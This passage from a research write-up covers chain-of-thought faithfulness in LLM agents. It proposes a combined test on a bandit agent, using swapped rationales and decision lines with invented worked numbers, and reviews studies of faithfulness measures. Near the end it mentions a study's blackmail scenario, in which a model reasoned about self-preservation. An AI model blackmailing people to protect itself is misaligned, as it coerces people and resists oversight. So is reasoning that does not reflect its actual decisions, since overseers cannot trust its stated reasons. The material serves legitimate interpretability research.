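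Researchers have to change a fact and see whether the action changes to find out whether a model uses that fact, just as the earlier experiments changed the reasoning. When researchers removed the history from household situations where the correct action depended on an earlier observation, JEV's accuracy fell from 87% to 14%. So JEV was using the history, even though it often combined the facts in it badly.

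Changing a single fact had much less effect in customer service. The researchers edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but they changed their action in only 22–57% of cases, depending on the model. The test recorded only the chosen action, so even where the action stayed the same, the edit may have made the right one more likely. If it did, these would be action-selection failures in models that had written no reasoning.

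## A combined test, worked through on a bandit agent

Each method described so far can rule out some explanations of a knowing-doing gap but not others. Using the methods together on one agent can distinguish most of the explanations. The agent in this example plays the button bandit that Schmied and colleagues used. It writes correct UCB scores, which rank an untried yellow button highest, and then presses green, the best of the buttons it has tried.

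### The procedure

1. Require a decision line. The prompt asks for the scores, then a line such as "DECISION: yellow", then the action. A second set of games uses the same prompt without the decision line.
2. Score the premises, the conclusion and the action separately. A program checks whether the scores put yellow first, which button the decision line names, and which button the agent presses. It drops any press that the harness made at random.
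3. Record the prompt action.
4. Swap the rationale. The record of past presses stays the same, but an argument for a different button replaces the model's own. The inserted text stops before the decision line, so the model has to write that line itself.
5. Append only a decision sentence. The model's reasoning stays as it was, followed by "So the right choice is yellow." One control sentence names green and another names no button.
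6. Force an answer after each sentence of the original reasoning.
7. Compare the most probable action with the sampled one, by recording the probability of every button as well as the press.

Steps 4 and 5 have to be separate because a model may choose a button just because it is named, without using any argument. In the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, a sentence that endorsed the model's most probable move without giving a new reason raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

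Step 6 has a similar weakness because a forced answer may only repeat a button just named in the text. Okcu and colleagues checked for this by looking only at points before the first move proposed in the reasoning. The agent's preference for its eventual move grew almost as much at those points, so repetition didn't explain the growth.

### What each explanation predicts

| Step | Post-hoc rationalisation | Disconnected reasoning | Action-selection failure | Invalid conclusion | Measurement error |
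|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision line | Names green | Names either button | Names either button | Names green | Gap disappears |
| 2. Separate scoring | Scores or closing remarks favour green | Scores right, press wrong | Scores right, press wrong | Scores right, decision wrong, press matches decision | All three agree |
| 3. Prompt action | Green | Green, as often as with reasoning | Green, more often than with reasoning | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
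| 4. Swapped rationale | Still green, with a new excuse | No change | Shifts towards the button argued for, but green stays ahead | Decision may contradict the new argument too | Press follows the argument |
| 5. Decision sentence | Little change | No change | Shifts towards the button named | Press follows the sentence | Press follows the sentence |
| 6. Forced answers | Green from the start | Green at a steady probability | Green's lead shrinks but survives | Turn to green near the conclusion | Settle on the button the reasoning supports |
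| 7. Most probable action | Green | Green | Green | Green | The button the reasoning supports |

An invalid conclusion may come from one of the other faults, and the swap can show which. If an argument for yellow makes "DECISION: yellow" more likely, but still less likely than "DECISION: green", the cause is an action-selection failure. If the argument doesn't change the probability of "DECISION: yellow", the reasoning is disconnected from the decision.

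Rationalisation and disconnection give similar results in most rows. Step 2 does most to separate them, because it shows whether the text defends green.

### Three invented agents

All the numbers in this example are invented. To keep it simple, the agent has only two plausible choices, green and yellow. The log-odds of green are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by yellow's. The record of rewards in the prompt favours green by 2, which makes green about 7.4 times as likely as yellow. A rationale then shifts the log-odds by k towards the button it supports:

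P(green) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 − k)) after an argument for yellow

P(green) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 + k)) after an argument for green

| Agent | Green after an argument for yellow | Green after an argument for green |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 88% | 88% |
| k = 1 | 73% | 95% |
| k = 4 | 12% | 99.8% |

In ordinary play, all three agents argue correctly for yellow. The first two then usually press green, and their transcripts would look much the same. We can't tell these two apart by the size of the gap, because a disconnected agent whose prompt favoured green by 1 instead of 2 would also press green 73% of the time.

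Replacing the argument for yellow with one for green distinguishes the two agents. The swap changes nothing for the agent with k = 0, whose reasoning is disconnected from its actions. It raises the share of green presses by 22 percentage points for the agent with k = 1, which has an action-selection failure.

The prompt action is less useful here because each of the three agents would press green 88% of the time without any reasoning. The second agent's rate falls to 73% when it reasons, which suggests that writing a rationale affects its choice, but not that the content of the rationale does.

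The third agent has hardly any gap. Yellow is its most probable choice after a correct rationale, and the remaining 12% of green presses come from the random draw. Step 7 is meant to catch these cases. A single green press from this agent looks the same as one from the others, but the recorded probabilities show that the agent favoured yellow.

The size of the random part depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that divides the log-odds before the draw. Okcu and colleagues used 0.7, at which the third agent would press green after 5% of correct rationales instead of 12%, and the second agent after 81% instead of 73%. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes its most probable action, so the first two agents would press green every time and we couldn't tell them apart from their presses alone.

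### How many trials

The natural design is paired. The researcher takes a point in a game, runs the agent from there once with an argument for green and once with an argument for yellow, and samples a press each time. Only pairs in which the presses differ are informative. Let b be the share of all pairs in which the agent presses green only after the argument for green, and c the share in which it presses green only after the argument for yellow. For the agent with k = 1, b is 25.6% and c is 3.5%.

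McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares b with c. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = [1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

pairs, which comes to 45 here. The formula runs slightly low for small samples, so 60 would be a safer number. Each pair should come from a different game, because an agent that neglects a button at one step will often neglect it at the next. The 64 games in the original bandit experiment would be just enough.

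A weaker influence takes many more trials to detect. With k = 0.5, the test needs about 157 pairs. If k stays at 1 but the prompt favours green by 4 instead of 2, it needs about 250, because the agent then presses green at least 95% of the time after either argument. With k = 4 and the original prompt, fewer than ten pairs would usually be enough.

The informative pairs also give an estimate of k. In this model, b/c equals e^(2k), so k is half the natural logarithm of b/c, however strongly the prompt favours green. This makes it possible to compare two agents, or two stages of training, even when one has a much stronger initial preference.

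Showing that an agent is disconnected takes more data than showing that it isn't. With 60 pairs, the difference for an agent with k = 0 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. An agent with k = 0.5 would show a difference of 11 points, so the result couldn't rule out k = 0.5. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 pairs.

Researchers who can read the model's probabilities need fewer trials, because they can compare the log-odds after the two arguments without sampling noise. They still need a range of games, because k may vary from one decision to another.

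### Measures tested against known answers

A test like this should first be validated on models where the correct diagnosis is known. Recent attempts to validate existing faithfulness measures this way have had poor results.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) altered the facts stored in a model so that they knew the reason for its answer. One altered model should answer that Paris is not the capital of France because it has Berlin stored as the capital, and another because it has London. For the first model, a good measure should rate the explanation about Berlin as more faithful than the one about London. Guessing would get half of these comparisons right.

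The evaluation covered seven kinds of measure, including the four edits to reasoning that Lanham and colleagues introduced, on four tasks and two models. No measure beat guessing in all eight combinations of task and model. Paraphrasing did best, beating guessing in five. Replacing the reasoning with filler picked the right explanation 82% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B on simple facts, but only 28% of the time for Gemma-2-9B on the same task.

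Measures based on changes in probability did much better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed. When Zaman and Srivastava cut the reasoning short on simple facts, the probability version was right 75% of the time and the yes-or-no version 3%. Much of that difference comes from ties, which the researchers count as failures. The yes-or-no version gives both explanations the same score if neither changes the answer. The ties also show how much information a yes-or-no record loses, which is another reason to record probabilities in the bandit test.

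The answers they treat as known are also not fully certain. On a task about analogies between capitals, the alterations often seem not to have worked, so the model's real reason was unclear.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared measures of faithfulness with human judgements instead. One common measure removes each step of the reasoning in turn and records how much the probability of the answer changes, with a larger change taken to mean more faithful reasoning. Reasoning that people had labelled faithful scored higher on this measure than reasoning labelled unfaithful only 35% of the time.

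They suggest that deleting a step makes little difference when a model has really solved the problem, because it can work the step out again. It may not be able to do this if it built its argument around a given answer. Among correct answers, removing a step changed the answer's probability by 0.23 on average when the reasoning was faithful and by 0.41 when it was a rationalisation.

The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), in which two experts read each piece of reasoning and marked the steps that made it unfaithful. Readers can't see whether a text caused an answer, so the labels may be at fault as well as the measure. Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of examples, where a hint had changed the model's answer without appearing in the reasoning. However, they took the faithful examples in that set from problems the model could solve without a hint, where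 it should recover most easily from a deletion.

For the bandit agent, this is a reason to swap the argument instead of deleting parts of it. If an experimenter removes the sentence saying that yellow is untried, the model can still infer from the record that it has never pressed yellow.

A second result from the same study is more worrying for research on the knowing-doing gap, which always involves a wrong action. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the measures based on deletions, logical support or argument structure did detectably better than chance. A language model acting as a judge did better, but it scored a random unfaithful example as more unfaithful than a random faithful one only 68% of the time, compared with 83% when the answer was right.

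Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried to measure the two routes to the answer separately. They blocked the answer's access to either the prompt or the reasoning inside the network and recorded how much the answer's probabilities changed. To check the measures, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. But blocking the reasoning had less effect on Qwen3-8B, which by this measure would make it the less faithful model.

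A measure based on the answer's sensitivity to small changes in each token ranked the models in the expected order. But with only two models, a random ranking would produce that order half the time. A model can also acknowledge a hint without being guided by its reasoning.

Jia and colleagues also found that the results of blocking the prompt became erratic when the model was nearly certain of its answer. The bandit test has the same problem, since effects are hard to measure when a model presses green 99% of the time. Researchers should choose decisions where the prompt gives the model only a moderate preference.

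The bandit setting makes it easy to build agents with a known fault. For a disconnected agent, the harness can delete the model's rationale before prompting it for the press. For an agent that depends on its reasoning, the harness can hide the record of rewards when the model chooses. Adding a fixed bonus to green's logit in that second agent would create an action-selection failure of known strength. If the procedure can't distinguish these three agents, its result on an ordinary agent means little.

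### When the test changes the behaviour

Writing a decision line may lead a model to recheck its scores and correct itself, which would close the gap the line is meant to measure. The test includes games without a decision line to detect this. If greedy presses after correct scores are much rarer in the games with the line, the line is preventing some failures, and those that remain may be unusual. Wang's results don't show how large this effect is, because the poker prompts that asked for a decision line also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

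The experimenter can read the model's conclusion without disturbing the game. The model plays with no decision line, and the experimenter copies its text up to the point just before the action. The experimenter then adds "DECISION:" to the copy and records the probability the model assigns to each button. The game continues from the original text.

Swapped rationales have a different problem, since text that a model didn't write often has less influence on its output. Macar and colleagues avoid this by sampling many continuations from the model itself and keeping those with the intended meaning.

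That method is hard to apply to an argument for green, since a correct UCB calculation never supports green while yellow is untried. A competent model should also reject such an argument, which would look like a disconnection between its reasoning and its choice. Games with two untried buttons solve both problems, because arguments for yellow and for orange are then equally correct and the model can write either. If its choice between yellow and orange follows the argument, but it still usually presses green, then the reasoning does influence the choice, but green's record outweighs it.

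Macar and colleagues' method can also show which sentences in the reasoning affect the decision. In their blackmail scenario, they removed statements about self-preservation and generated new text until the idea did not return. This took only about one to four attempts, and the decision hardly changed. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. In the bandit game, the same procedure could compare how much the UCB scores and the closing remark that green is "high enough to warrant another try" affect the agent's choice.

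### When low reliance means an easy task

As with the edits by Lanham and colleagues, an unchanged answer may only mean that the question was easy. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) tested a measure that counts every match between a model's answers with and without reasoning as a sign of unfaithfulness. They tried it on three families of open models and found that weak models could also score as unfaithful because they kept choosing the same letter.

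To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, measured how often a model chose the same letter again without reasoning, and divided the original score by that rate. The corrected score rose closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), while the original score had almost no relationship with it (R² = 0.025). They conclude that the measure may mostly reflect how well a model can do the task.

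Part of that relationship comes from the correction, which divides a model's score by how often it chooses the same letter after the options are shuffled. With four options, an accurate model does this only about a quarter of the time, because the right answer has usually moved, so the correction multiplies its score by about four. A model that always chooses A has its score divided by one, which leaves it unchanged. The basic warning about easy questions still holds.

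In the bandit game, swapping the rationale is more informative at steps where the agent has not yet tried every button. Once it has tried each one many times, the record alone may be enough to identify the best choice, and a sensible agent will press that button regardless of the swapped rationale.

### Consistency and influence

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which is necessary for faithfulness but not enough. A model could produce its answer and its explanation by separate internal processes that happen to agree. When they ran existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the tests gave different results for the same models and data. *Position* (2026) likewise treats the edits by Lanham and colleagues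 as a test of self-consistency, which it describes as something developers can train for.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives a simple case in which a chain's consistency doesn't show whether the model uses each step to compute the next. A small model learns chains in which each step follows from the one before. If the training data contain no errors, the model can compute the last step either from the middle one or directly from the start. Both methods fit the data perfectly and produce consistent chains. We can tell which one the model uses only by changing the middle step and checking whether the last step changes.

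The objection applies fully to step 2 of the bandit test, which only compares the scores, the decision and the press. It is weaker against the swap, which measures whether changing the text changes the press. But a large effect wouldn't prove that the model followed the argument, because it might just be responding to how often the text mentions yellow. A control rationale that mentions yellow just as often but argues for green would detect this.

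### Several causes in one agent

An agent can have several faults at once, although the table of predictions treats the explanations as alternatives. Suppose that k is 0 in half of an agent's decisions and 4 in the other half, and that the prompt favours green by 2 throughout. After an argument for yellow, the agent presses green 88% of the time when k is 0 and 12% when k is 4, which averages 50%. An agent with k = 2 in every decision would also press green 50% of the time. After an argument for green, the first agent would press green 94% of the time and the second 98%, a difference that is hard to detect.

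Half of the mixed agent's decisions don't depend on the reasoning at all, and the other half usually follow it. This wouldn't show in the averages, which would make both agents appear to have a moderate action-selection problem. Repeating the swap many times at the same point in a game would show the difference, because each of the mixed agent's decisions would give a result near 88% or 12%, not 50%. The researcher could then look for what the disconnected decisions have in common, such as a long run of rewards from green or a rationale that ran out of space before the decision.
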